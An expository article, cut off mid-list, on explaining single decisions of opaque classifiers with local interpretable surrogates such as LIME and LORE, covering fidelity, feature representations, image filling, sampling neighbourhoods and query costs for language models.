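# The black box outcome explanation problem: explaining one decision of an opaque classifier with a local interpretable surrogate

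## What the problem asks

The black box outcome explanation problem is the task of explaining a single decision of a classifier whose workings are hidden or too complex for a person to follow. In a standard example, a 22-year-old with no job and no car applies to borrow 10,000, the bank's software returns "deny", and the applicant wants to know why. A short statement that links the refusal to details of the application, such as age and employment, would help. A general description of the bank's lending would not explain this decision, nor would a printout of the software, which may be a neural network with millions of numerical settings.

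*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) gives such a statement for this applicant: if the applicant is 25 or younger, has no job and requests more than 5,000, then "deny". It adds that the application would have been granted if the applicant were over 25 and requested at most 5,000, or worked as a clerk and had a car. The paper's method, LORE, finds these conditions without looking inside the bank's software. It fits a simple model, the surrogate, to the software's behaviour near this one application and takes the explanation from that model.

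The explanation concerns the decision the classifier gave, whether or not it was correct. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) ties explanation only to the predicted label, not to the prediction error. Even if the refusal was a mistake because the applicant would have repaid, one can still ask what produced it.

### The formal statement

A classifier is a function that takes the description of a case and returns one of a fixed set of classes. Guidotti and colleagues write it as b: X^(m) → Y, where m is the number of features and Y is the set of possible decisions. An instance x is a list of m features with their values. The loan application has four features, and the possible decisions are "grant" and "deny". The classifier is a black box if the observer does not know its internals, or knows them but cannot interpret them. Neural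 networks are the standard example, but a complicated mix of old software and hand-written expert rules would also qualify, so b need not be learned from data.

The decision boundary of b is the set of points where its decision changes from one class to another. On a plot of age against amount, with the other two features held fixed, the boundary is the line that separates refusals from grants. It may be straight or winding.

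Given a black box b and an instance x, the problem is to find an explanation e of the decision b(x), where e belongs to E, a domain of things that humans can interpret. E might contain if-then rules or lists of words with weights; the definition doesn't specify which. It also sets no test of whether e is true, so any readable sentence about loans could belong to E, and the method has to supply any connection between e and the black box.

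In the surrogate approach the connection comes in two steps:

1. c = ζ(b, x). A procedure ζ takes the black box and the instance and builds the surrogate c. In practice ζ makes up artificial cases near x, puts them to b, records the answers and fits c to them.
2. e = ε(c, x). A second procedure ε, which the paper calls the explanation logic, derives the explanation from c. If c is a decision tree, ε follows the applicant's path through the tree and collects the conditions along it.

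The second step does not use the black box b, so the explanation e describes the surrogate c and applies to b only to the extent that c imitates b near x. The formula does not require that c(x) = b(x), although the text around it asks for a c that imitates b accurately in the neighbourhood. Agreement on x seems to be the minimum requirement, since a surrogate that grants the loan can hardly explain why b refused it.

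In the same year, the same six researchers published a different definition in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018). It starts from b and a dataset D. A building function f takes these and returns a surrogate c = f(b, D), which must be able to mimic b. An explaining function ε then returns the explanation e = ε(b, c, x). Because f does not take x as an input, a literal reading implies that the same surrogate would serve every instance. The survey gives f the same inputs and outputs when it defines the explanation of a whole model. The surrogate can be local only if someone picks or generates the records in D around x. In the LORE definition, the surrogate depends explicitly on x, so a new instance requires a new surrogate.

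*ReasonX* (2026), a system for reasoning over decision trees, supports surrogates of the whole model and local surrogates. For a surrogate of the whole model, the user labels the training data with a neural network and fits a tree of depth three to those labels. For a local surrogate, the user first chooses an instance and generates a neighbourhood around it, and the explanations hold only for that instance.

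The survey's definition is also more explicit in requiring the surrogate to imitate b and in naming the data. The LORE definition leaves the data implicit in ζ, because the paper does not assume access to the records used to train b, or even that such records exist. The survey acknowledges that outsiders generally lack the training set, but notes that most of the methods it reviews use it anyway. The survey also makes b an input to the explaining function, which allows a final check against the black box, such as whether a change that turns the surrogate's refusal into a grant does the same in the bank's software. The second step of the LORE definition does not provide for such a check, though a user can make one afterwards.

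### Three neighbouring problems

The survey describes three other problems alongside outcome explanation. The goal of model explanation is a readable model that mimics b on all inputs, which a banking regulator might use to understand the whole lending policy. The goal of model inspection is a picture or text that shows how b behaves, such as a plot of the refusal rate against age, without requiring a readable substitute for b. Transparent box design uses a dataset of past decisions to build a classifier that people can read directly. It involves no black box, and a bank would replace its existing software with the new classifier.

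These problems overlap somewhat. A readable model of the whole classifier would also explain the single refusal, and a transparent replacement would explain any decision it made itself. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the surrogate method LIME, points out that a model faithful to b everywhere would also be faithful near x, but that nobody can reliably find a readable one for complex classifiers. Outcome explanation requires faithfulness only near x. It also requires different information, since a feature can matter overall but be irrelevant to the case at hand. In a toy dataset from Baehrens and colleagues, one class fills a triangle. Both coordinates matter equally over all the data, but along two of the triangle's edges the classification depends almost entirely on one of them.

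Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018), in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, distinguish a data scientist who develops a model together with its explanation from one who can observe only the decisions of a model that others designed. The refused applicant's adviser would be in the second situation, which they call harder. Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, also distinguish methods that work on any classifier (model-agnostic) from methods made for one type. In their terms, LIME and LORE are post hoc (they explain an existing model), local and model-agnostic.

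### The usual surrogates, and size as a stand-in for readability

Most of this work uses one of three kinds of model as the surrogate. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The sign of a weight shows the direction in which the feature pushes the output, and its magnitude shows how strongly. A decision tree is a branching series of tests, such as "is age at most 25?", that ends in leaves, each of which carries a class. A decision rule has the form "if these conditions hold, then this class". Each path through a tree to a leaf is such a rule, and each case follows exactly one path. Rules that don't come from a tree can overlap, so a single applicant may satisfy two rules with opposite conclusions, and the conflict then has to be resolved in some way.

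A linear model, decision tree or rule can grow too large for anyone to understand. Ribeiro and colleagues remark that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly to a prediction, no user will comprehend it, even if they can see every weight. Researchers therefore limit the number of non-zero weights in a linear model, the depth of a tree, or the number of conditions in a rule. In their survey, Guidotti and colleagues call size a rough approximation to comprehensibility, which seems fair. They note that domain experts may prefer a larger and more sophisticated model, and that none of the works they review ran real experiments on how long people need to understand an explanation.

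Even the size of a decision tree depends on what is counted. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), Craven and Shavlik measured trees by the number of internal nodes and by the number of symbols in the tests. On a dataset of votes in the US Congress, two standard tree-learning algorithms produced trees with 20.1 and 19.2 internal nodes, but 20.1 and 77.3 symbols. The trees with more symbols used compound tests of the form "at least m of these n conditions hold". Neither count shows whether a reader finds one such test easier than several plain ones.

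### Accuracy, fidelity and hit

A small surrogate is useless if it does not match the black box. Fidelity and the hit both measure this match, whereas accuracy is the share of cases on which a classifier gives the correct decision. Fidelity is the share of cases, in a stated set of examples, on which the surrogate gives the same decision as the black box. It is calculated like accuracy, with the black box's output in place of the truth. The hit compares the two only on the instance x being explained, and is 1 if c(x) = b(x) and 0 otherwise.

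The table below shows ten invented loan applications. Application 1 is the instance x. For the "correct" column, we assume that someone knows which applicants would have repaid.

| Application | Correct decision | Black box b | Surrogate c | b correct? | c correct? | c agrees with b? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (x) | grant | deny | deny | no | no | yes |
| 2 | deny | deny | deny | yes | yes | yes |
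| 3 | grant | deny | deny | no | no | yes |
| 4 | grant | grant | grant | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | deny | grant | grant | no | no | yes |
| 6 | deny | deny | deny | yes | yes | yes |
| 7 | grant | deny | deny | no | no | yes |
| 8 | grant | grant | grant | yes | yes | yes |
| 9 | deny | grant | grant | no | no | yes |
| 10 | deny | deny | grant | yes | no | no |

The surrogate's accuracy is 4 out of 10, worse than the average for coin flips. Its fidelity is 9 out of 10 and its hit is 1. It would make a very poor lending policy, but it imitates this black box rather well because it reproduces the black box's mistakes. Now suppose the single disagreement falls on application 1 instead of application 10, so that c grants the loan to x and refuses applicant 10. Fidelity is still 9 out of 10 and accuracy rises to 6 out of 10, but the hit is now 0, and the surrogate can't explain the refusal of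 x because it doesn't refuse x.

Accuracy and fidelity can also differ in real results. Craven and Shavlik trained neural networks on four tasks and extracted a decision tree from each. On heart-disease data, the trees had an accuracy of 81.8% and a fidelity of 94.1%. On a task of recognising promoters, which are regulatory stretches of DNA, accuracy was 87.6% and fidelity only 85.7%, so the trees were right more often than they agreed with the networks. The networks' own accuracy was 90.6%. Because the task has two classes, the tree must have been right and the network wrong on between 5 and 6% of the test examples. Those examples raise the tree's accuracy as a classifier but count as errors when the tree is used to explain the network.

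A fidelity figure also means little unless we know which examples it was measured on. Craven and Shavlik used held-out test data from the whole problem. Guidotti and colleagues measured LORE's fidelity on the neighbourhood Z, the artificial examples near x to which they fitted the surrogate. They also used the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, instead of the plain share of matching predictions. Figures from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

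### Earlier work

The approach joins two older lines of research, the first of which is the imitation of classifiers. Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN algorithm treated a trained neural network as an oracle, a source that returns the class of any case given to it. Ordinary tree-learning runs short of data as the tree grows, because each split leaves fewer examples for the next. TREPAN could generate new cases that satisfied all the conditions leading to a given node and have the network label them, so it always had at least 1,000 examples to consider before choosing a split. The procedure did not depend on the network's architecture, and Craven and Shavlik pointed out that it would work on other opaque classifiers. The resulting tree, limited to 15 internal nodes, described the whole network.

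The other line of work is about explaining single conclusions. Baehrens and colleagues trace it to expert systems of the late 1980s and early 1990s, whose builders explained a conclusion by leaving out a piece of evidence and measuring how much the conclusion changed. By 2008, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko, were explaining the predictions of trained classifiers in the same way, by leaving out features.

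Baehrens and colleagues explain a prediction by the gradient of the class probability at the input x, a list of numbers showing how a small increase in each feature would change the probability. Many classifiers output only a label, so for these they fitted a second classifier to the first one's labels, giving nearby examples more weight than distant ones, and took its gradient instead. They tested the method on a classifier that separates the iris species versicolor from setosa and virginica. Setosa flowers were classified as not versicolor because their petals were smaller, and virginica flowers because theirs were larger, so no single statement of the form "large petals count against versicolor" would have been right for the whole classifier.

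Their imitating classifier still covered the entire dataset. Ribeiro and colleagues objected that this makes it hard to stay faithful near any one point. In LIME, they fitted a linear surrogate to examples weighted by their closeness to x. Two years later, LORE kept the local fit but replaced the linear model with a decision tree.

### What the approach assumes

For the surrogate's explanation to count as an explanation of b(x), five things have to hold:

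- The person building the surrogate can query b at will, which means putting any number of cases to it and seeing the decisions.
- That person knows the range of values each feature can take.
- The decision boundary of b is simple near x.
- The reader of the explanation understands the surrogate, be it a set of rules or a list of weights.
- What holds of c near x also holds of b near x.

Unlimited queries are realistic in some settings, such as the two that Guidotti and colleagues mention, a court case and a company that stress-tests its own product. The refused applicant has no such access, and Pedreschi and colleagues acknowledge that an outsider may hold only a fixed sample of past decisions. Some methods need more than decisions. *ABLE* (2025), for example, assumes that the black box returns its prediction probabilities for any input. It fits a logistic regression (a linear model that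 outputs a probability) within a set radius of the instance.

It can also be hard to know which features the black box uses. Pedreschi and colleagues warn that it may use more than the applicant typed into the form, by inferring further features from the answers or drawing on other sources. The surrogate can explain the decision only in terms of the features it has. If the bank's software looks up the average income of the applicant's street, a surrogate that has only age, job, amount and car will attribute the effect of that income to one of those four features or miss it.

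Pedreschi and colleagues defend the assumption of a simple boundary. If the boundary were complicated around every training example, they argue, the black box would probably have overfitted, meaning that it had fitted accidents of its training data and would do badly on new cases. That contradicts the premise that it is a good classifier. But the boundary could still be complicated around the example being explained, even if it isn't around every example. An outsider checking somebody else's model also cannot take for granted that it is a good classifier. And a boundary might be complicated because the subject is, not because the model overfitted.

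Ribeiro and colleagues accept that where b is highly nonlinear even close to x, there may be no faithful linear explanation. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) treats this as a current weakness of linear surrogates. Its own method combines more local sampling with a surrogate that can follow curved boundaries, and it reduced the error in imitating b by 32% on average compared with earlier local methods. So the assumption can be relaxed, but *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) points out that the surrogate must be simple enough to interpret and still have the capacity to capture the local boundary. Extra capacity usually makes a model harder to read, which makes the assumption about the reader harder to satisfy. Guidotti and colleagues ask only that the reader can follow elementary logical rules. Ribeiro and colleagues think interpretability depends on the audience. A machine-learning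 practitioner may cope with a small probabilistic network, while a layperson would do better with a few weighted features.

The step from c to b is the least secure of the five, even when fidelity is high. Baehrens and colleagues noticed that when they explained classifiers by imitating their labels, two different classifiers that agreed on all the labels received the same explanation. One bank's software might refuse young applicants because of their age, and another's because of their short employment records. If every example in the neighbourhood is either young with a short record or older with a long one, the two programs return identical answers and get the same surrogate. An artificial applicant aged 22 with a long employment record would distinguish them, provided that employment record is among the features and someone submits such a case.

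## The features of the explanation and the queries to the classifier

A person can read all four features of the loan application, but most classifiers of text and images take inputs that nobody could read. Ribeiro and colleagues mention text classifiers that use word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers standing for words, and image classifiers that take three colour values for every pixel. A surrogate fitted to such numbers might imitate the black box well and still be useless as an explanation, because its largest weight could belong to the 211th number of an embedding. The surrogate therefore uses interpretable features, which describe the same input in terms a person can understand, whatever features the black box uses.

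LIME represents each case as a binary code with one digit per interpretable feature. A digit is 1 if the case shares that feature with the instance x and 0 otherwise, so the code of x is all ones. The surrogate c works only on these codes. The black box b can't take a code as input, so LIME must turn the code of each perturbed example back into a full text, image or application before querying b. How well this conversion works depends on the type of data.

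### Words, image patches and ranges of numbers

Text is the easiest case. Each feature is the presence of one word from the original text, and a 0 deletes that word. For the film review "not a good film", the code 0111 gives "a good film". LIME passes this text to b, and if b returns a probability of 0.9 for "positive", LIME records the pair (0111, 0.9) for fitting the surrogate. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, point out that each code leads back to exactly one text, provided that the rule for splitting the text into words stays fixed. Many text classifiers also accept inputs of any length, so LIME can remove the word entirely.

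For an image, the features are superpixels, patches of adjacent and similar pixels that a segmentation algorithm finds. A value of 1 keeps the patch and 0 hides it. Most image classifiers need a value for every pixel, so a hidden patch has to be filled in rather than deleted. Ribeiro and colleagues describe greying it out, while LIME's software by default fills it with its average colour. The patches follow edges and colours and may not match anything a person would name. According to Sokol and Flach, patches that a user draws, or that an algorithm fits to whole objects, usually work better, though a method that needs user input is hard to run at scale.

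LIME cuts each numerical feature into ranges, and a 1 means that a case falls in the same range as the instance. Suppose it cuts age at 25, 40 and 60, and the amount requested at 5,000 and 15,000. The refused applicant, who is 22 and wants 10,000, falls in the lowest age range and the middle range of amounts. With the digits in the order age, job, amount and car, the code 0111 describes someone from a different age range who resembles the applicant in the other three respects. To turn this code into an application, LIME has to pick one of the three other age ranges at random and draw an age within it. It also has to draw an amount, because a 1 fixes only the range. The table shows two such draws for this code, with invented numbers.

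| Step | First draw | Second draw |
|---|---|---|
| Binary code | 0111 | 0111 |
| Age range picked | 41 to 60 | 26 to 40 |
| Full application | age 47, no job, 8,300, no car | age 28, no job, 14,200, no car |
| Answer of b (probability of "deny") | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Record for the fit | (0111, 0.55) | (0111, 0.93) |

The surrogate has to give both cases the same output because the code does not contain the ages and amounts that caused the difference. Sokol and Flach attribute part of the instability of explanations to these random steps. For tabular data, they recommend generating complete applications first and then computing their codes. This avoids having to guess an application from its code, but the code still omits the detail within each range, and the examples no longer automatically lie near x.

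### What the choice of features rules out

Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No explanation in terms of present and absent superpixels can express this rule, because the brown tone belongs to the whole photograph and every patch that LIME leaves in place still has it. Greying out patches might lower the probability of "retro" a little each time, and the surrogate would then give the most weight to the patches whose removal lowered it most, perhaps a face or a parked car. A reader could conclude that the model reacts to old cars. A feature with the values "original tone" and "neutral tone" would expose the rule, but someone has to suspect the tone before adding it.

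LIME deletes words but never reorders them, so it also can't show that b treats "the dog bit the man" differently from "the man bit the dog". When the features are ranges, the explanation can only place a threshold where the ranges were cut. If the bank refuses everyone under 23, an explanation built on the range "up to 25" will give the wrong threshold. A 0 for age also groups all the other ranges together, so if b refuses people over 60 as well as the young, the 0 can cover both refused and accepted ages.

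By default, LIME cuts each numerical feature at the quartiles of the training data, so each range holds a quarter of the records, and it uses the same cuts for every instance. The number of ranges also affects the weights. Sokol and Flach compare reusing the cuts to cutting up one picture and using the patches on another. They prefer to let a decision tree choose the cuts, so that the cases within each cell get similar answers from the classifier. On a dataset of Boston house prices, a tree needed 80 cells to do better than the 441 cells that quartiles produced, and on diabetes data it needed 224 cells to do better than 428. Some of this advantage is expected because the tree uses the answers to choose its cuts, while the quartiles ignore them. The test also used the true values in the datasets instead of a black box's predictions.

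### Filling the hole

The fill used for hidden patches is part of the query, and it can greatly change the classifier's output. Sokol and Flach took a photograph that the image network Inception v3 classifies as an Eskimo dog with 83% probability, and hid every patch except one. The probability was 77% when the hidden patches were filled with their average colours and 9% when they were filled with black, although the binary code was the same.

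Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, compared the explanations produced by the two kinds of replacement colour, fitting the surrogate twice to the same set of codes. With average colours, the two most important patches had weights of 0.409 and 0.326. With black, the same patches had weights of 0.299 and 0.332, so their order was reversed. Average colours act like a coarse blur. They barely alter a patch that was already nearly uniform, and where the patches follow the outline of the dog, the outline survives. Snow painted in its average colour still looks like snow, so the query hardly tests whether the snow matters.

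Sokol and Flach also ran a larger test on 100 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. They divided each photograph into between 5 and 40 patches, hid growing numbers of them with eight different fillings, and measured how much the probability of the original top class changed. Average colours changed it least, and the gap widened as the patches became smaller. Black, white, four other fixed colours and random colours all had similar effects. Sokol and Flach conclude that one should avoid average colours because they remove too little information. That seems right, but a large drop in probability doesn't prove that a black filling removes information cleanly. A dog covered in black polygons is unlike any photograph in the network's training data. That alone may lower the probability, and the test can't separate this effect from the loss of information.

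Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, try to avoid both problems by filling the hidden patches with an inpainting model, a neural network that completes the missing parts of a picture. Their method, LILI, otherwise leaves LIME's procedure almost unchanged. An earlier method, LIME-G, used an older inpainting model, DeepFill. LILI uses the newer LaMa, which Lindl and colleagues preferred to more realistic but slower models because LIME typically needs about 1,000 altered images for each explanation.

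Inpainting can be good enough to restore the object it was meant to remove. In one picture the hidden area covered almost all of three rose hips, and LaMa painted them back in, apparently from the slivers still visible at its edge. LILI therefore lets the user enlarge every hidden patch by a few pixels. On a picture of a sticking plaster, LILI ranked the plaster as the most important patch, whereas none of eight simple colour fillings did.

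Lindl and colleagues compared the three methods on ImageNet photographs, each time explaining the top class that Inception v3 predicted:

- **Realism.** They made five altered versions of each of 10,000 photographs and measured how far the altered images were from the real ones in the internal activations of an Inception network. The distance was 6.7 for LILI, 30.5 for LIME with average colours and 56.5 for LIME-G. By this measure, the older inpainting model was worse than flat paint.
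- **Quality of the explanation.** On 100 photographs, they cropped the picture to the patches with high weights and classified the crop. The score is lower, and better, when a small crop keeps a high probability for the original class. The mean was −1.82 for LILI with patches enlarged by three pixels and −1.63 for LIME.
- **Stability.** They explained each of 100 photographs ten times and compared the rankings of the top ten patches, where 1 means complete agreement. LIME scored 0.889, LILI 0.852 and LIME-G 0.723.

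The gain in realism is large, but the gain in quality is modest. The score is logarithmic, so a difference of 0.19 means a crop about 17% smaller at the same probability. Scores for single photographs varied far more than that, and enlarging the patches by eight pixels instead of three lost about two thirds of the gain. The crop test also doesn't check whether the surrogate matches the network on the altered images. Lindl and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the loss of stability. How LaMa fills one patch depends on which other patches are hidden, so the same 0 in the code can stand for different content in different examples.

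Text has the same problem in a milder form, because deleting words at random often leaves something no one would write. *LIME-LLM* (2026) uses a language model to fill the gaps with new wording, producing one fluent text for each binary code. The new wording is either neutral, so that the label should not change, or meant to move the text towards the decision boundary. This gave more stable and plausible explanations than random deletion or unconstrained rewriting. Both approaches make the explanation depend on a second opaque model, and any tendency in how that model fills gaps will affect the weights.

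### Probabilities, labels and classes

LIME can work with class probabilities or with labels alone, which it treats as 1 for the class of interest and 0 for anything else. Probabilities carry much more information per query. If getting a job lowered the loan applicant's probability of refusal from 0.95 to 0.60, the label would still be "deny", so the labels would not show the job's effect. If every perturbed example were labeled "deny", a surrogate could not learn what separates the classes, so a method that relies on labels, such as LORE, needs examples from both sides of the decision boundary.

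In *LIMEtree*, Sokol and Flach give the example of a picture that a classifier rates as 49% Labrador and 48% golden retriever, and another that it rates as 98% Siberian husky. If the classifier returned only labels, the two answers would look equally certain. Probabilities show the difference, but an overconfident classifier pushes them close to 0 and 1, where they are hardly more informative than labels.

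With more than two classes, LIME fits a separate surrogate to each class it explains. This needs no extra queries, since one query normally returns the probabilities of all the classes. But each surrogate contrasts its class with all the others combined. The same patch of fur may count in favour of both "Eskimo dog" and "Siberian husky", and the two separate lists of weights don't show why the network gave one a higher probability than the other. LIMEtree instead fits one regression tree (a decision tree that predicts numbers) to the probabilities of several classes at once, so the classes share the same branches and the user can compare them directly.

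### What the queries cost

Since LIME fits a new surrogate for every instance, its running time depends on the number of perturbed examples and how long b takes to answer each one, not on the size of b's training data. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees using 5,000 perturbed examples, but around 10 minutes for one from an Inception image network. More recently, using a modern graphics processor, Lindl and colleagues measured 4.4 seconds per image for LIME on Inception v3, about 9 seconds for LIME-G and a little over 12 for LILI, which spends more than half of that time on filling.

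### Fixed records and missing features

All of this assumes that the investigator can make up a case and get the classifier's decision on it. In their survey, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues leave aside two harder situations, one in which the investigator has only a fixed set of records and one in which the investigator has only some of the features.

An adviser who holds 400 of the bank's past decisions can still fit a surrogate and give more weight to applicants who resemble the client. But perhaps only six of the 400 are close to a 22-year-old with no job and no car who wants 10,000, and six cases are too few to estimate the effects of four features. Including less similar applicants makes the fit more stable but less local. The adviser also cannot submit an artificial applicant to separate the effects of two features that always occur together in the records. The adviser could train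 a second classifier on all 400 records and query it freely, but the surrogate would then explain the second classifier instead of the bank's, and the second classifier's errors would add to the surrogate's own.

Missing features, such as the street income mentioned earlier, also limit how well a surrogate can match b. Suppose ten past applicants agree in age, job, amount and car, but the bank refused seven because of their street income and accepted the other three. A surrogate that uses only the four features visible to the adviser gives all ten the same answer, so it can agree with b on at most seven, however flexible it is. Querying b doesn't fully solve this. If every test application carries the client's address, the hidden income stays constant and the surrogate may match b almost perfectly, but only for that street, and the fidelity figure doesn't show this restriction.

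### Language models behind an interface

Many companies offer large language models only through an interface that takes a prompt and returns text, often without probabilities. A model that answers in free text is harder to explain, because a linear surrogate is fitted to numbers. If the output is a class with a probability, LIME needs little change. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) applies ordinary LIME to a classifier of unsafe prompts. It makes 1,500 versions of a prompt by deleting words at random, records the probability of "unsafe" for each, and fits a surrogate to the 25 most informative words.

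Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, get this number in two ways. If the model gives access to its probabilities, they keep the original answer y and compute how likely the model would be to write it after the altered prompt z:

S(z) = (1/ℓ) Σ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, z)

Here ℓ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the answer, and the sum runs over all of them. If only text is available, the model writes a new answer to z, and S(z) is the similarity between the new answer and the old one. Of several similarity measures tested on news summaries, BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by their meaning in context, gave the explanations closest to those from probabilities. In a survey, 88 machine-learning practitioners even rated the BERTScore explanations as the more faithful ones, though their ratings reflect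 their impressions, not how well the explanations match the model.

Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, adapt LIME in much the same way as a baseline for their own method. They delete whole sentences of the prompt because deleting single tokens breaks the syntax. They also point out that if the altered prompt leads the model to make the same point in other words, the probability of the original wording falls sharply, and LIME treats the paraphrase as a change. Similarity scores can miss a real change, since a long letter that ends in "deny" may be very similar to one that ends in "grant".

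*LAMP* (Chen, Ko and colleagues, 2025) perturbs the model's stated reasons and keeps the text fixed. Chen and colleagues ask the model to classify a text, list the factors behind its decision with an importance weight for each, and report a probability. Then they change the weights slightly, send them back with the same text, and record the new probability. The surrogate links the weights to the reported probabilities. The factors are easier to read than single words, but a model might change its probability simply because the prompt gives a factor more weight. The method tests whether the model's answers change consistently with the reasons it gives, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that those reasons cause the decision.

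Another complication is that a language model can respond differently to the same prompt. Scoring the original answer by its probability avoids this because the model generates no new text. Chen and colleagues treat the variation as noise around a linear relationship, which averages out over enough queries if it is unrelated to the perturbation. In the text-only setting, Rezaee and colleagues generate one new answer per altered prompt, so chance differences in wording affect the fit along with the missing sentences. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) makes small edits to the prompt's tokens and uses the model's whole distribution of possible outputs. In *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, Dehghani (2025) has the surrogate predict the distance between the distributions before and after the edit. Comparing distributions accounts for randomness most directly,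 but if the interface returns only text, estimating a distribution takes several queries per altered prompt.

Queries to a commercial model also cost money. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calculates that explaining 50 examples with 1,000 queries each would cost more than $100 with OpenAI's GPT-4o at the prices of the time. One way to reduce the number of queries is to use fewer, larger features. Monteiro Paes and colleagues start with sentences and break only the important ones into phrases or words. They also set the number of queries in proportion to the number of features, for example ten per feature, so a prompt of 20 sentences needs 200 queries instead of thousands. Rezaee and colleagues cap their version of LIME at 1,000 queries, which is enough to cover every combination when there are nine sentences or fewer, but only a tiny part of the roughly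 17 million combinations when there are 24. Dehghani reports results with as few as 30 altered prompts, which is very few for a long prompt because a linear surrogate for 30 words already has 30 weights to estimate.

The main method of Rezaee and colleagues instead trains a network in advance on 20,000 of the target model's responses, which takes about 30 hours on two graphics processors. The network can then explain new answers without any queries. But the method loses the local fit, because one network has to cover every prompt.

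Liu and colleagues still fit a local surrogate but send most of the queries to a cheap model, such as a small version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They first test on a sample from the task whether the cheap model's explanations reach at least 90% of the fidelity of explanations made with the expensive model. For each new instance, they then check that the two models give the same answer, and use the expensive model if the answers differ. They report that this cuts the cost by 88.2% while keeping over 90% of the fidelity. The saving depends on the task. For GPT-4o, the cost of LIME fell by a factor of up to 14 on sentiment analysis but less than 6 on multiple-choice questions. The check on each instance is weak, since two models can give the same answer for different reasons, and the fidelity test guarantees only an average over the task.

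## Choosing the examples near the instance

Guidotti and colleagues note that the neighbourhood Z is not given, so the method has to generate it. The choice of examples determines what "local" means. Suppose a bank refuses a loan application. If Z contains only unemployed 22-year-olds, the surrogate c cannot give age or employment any role in the refusal, whereas if Z covers applicants of every age and occupation, c describes the bank's general policy. Each surrogate might match the black box b well on its own examples, yet the two would give the applicant different reasons.

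There is no standard way to make Z. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) reviews nearly 50 variants of LIME and related methods, and around 30 of them change how the examples are made.

### Removing parts of the instance

For text and images, LIME makes each perturbed example by removing random parts of x. Ribeiro and colleagues first draw the number of parts to keep and then draw which ones, so the examples range from almost complete to almost empty. Each example then receives a proximity weight:

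π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is the distance between the example z and the instance x, and σ is the kernel width. The instance itself has weight 1, and an example's weight falls towards 0 as D grows. A small σ makes it fall quickly.

The effect of a given σ depends on the distance measure. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest straight-line distance for images and, for text, cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two codes. With straight-line distance, D² is the number of hidden patches. The table gives the weights for an instance with 20 parts.

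| Distance and kernel width | 1 part removed | 5 parts removed | 10 parts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line, σ = 0.25 | 0.0000001 | about 10⁻³⁵ | about 10⁻⁷⁰ |
| Straight-line, σ = 1 | 0.37 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |
| Straight-line, σ = 5 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Cosine, σ = 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

With σ = 0.25, an example missing half of the instance's parts gets a quarter of the instance's weight under cosine distance and almost none under straight-line distance.

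*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) traces much of LIME's instability to the first row of the table. It describes a version of LIME that keeps or hides each patch with equal probability, so a typical example loses about half its patches. With 20 patches, only about 2 draws in 100,000 hide one patch or none. Nearly all the examples therefore have negligible weights, and the fit depends mainly on a penalty that pulls the surrogate's coefficients towards zero. On ImageNet photographs, Tan and colleagues compared the 20 most important patches from repeated runs by their Jaccard index, the number of patches two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. At σ = 0.25 the index was only about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 examples per run.

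Nobody has found a width that suits every case. Knab and colleagues describe three variants that handle the choice differently. OptiLIME searches for a width that balances stability against fidelity, another variant adjusts the width during the fit, and ExplainExplore lets the user change the width and see how the explanation changes.

### Moving the weights into the sampling

GLIME avoids wasting examples by drawing close ones more often and then weighting all examples equally. It draws each example with a probability proportional to the old probability times the proximity weight. When patches are either kept or hidden, GLIME keeps each one independently with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)). At σ = 1 this probability is 0.73, so each example hides about five patches of a 20-patch picture.

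With enough examples, this version of GLIME gives the same explanation as ordinary LIME, so the change reduces the number of queries without altering what "local" means. Tan and colleagues prove upper bounds on the number of examples each method needs to come close to that explanation. The bound grows exponentially with the number of patches for LIME, but only polynomially for GLIME.

In a test on 100 photographs, GLIME gave stable explanations at σ = 0.25 with 200 to 400 examples. This result is hard to interpret. By the formula above, GLIME would keep each patch with a probability of 0.9999999 at this width, so 2,000 draws from a 20-patch picture would almost certainly all be the original picture. Explanations from runs that never alter the picture could agree without containing any information about it. The results at σ = 1 are more informative, and GLIME also needed fewer examples than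 LIME for the same stability there.

Another version of GLIME changes the neighbourhood by adding random noise to x instead of switching patches off. The examples can then lie as close to x as the user likes, and no fill colour is needed. LIME can't get that close, because hiding even one patch changes the image substantially. On ImageNet, LIME's examples were typically about 70% as far from x as an all-zero image is. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* also keeps its examples close to x, by drawing them from a ball.

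### Drawing each feature separately

The standard version of LIME for tables works differently, and Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out how it makes each example once the numerical features are cut into quartile ranges:

1. For each feature, pick one of the four ranges, all with the same probability.
2. Draw a value within that range from a bell curve, using the mean and spread of the training records in the range.
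3. Weight the example by exp(−k/(2ν²)), where k is the number of zeros in its binary code and ν is the kernel width.

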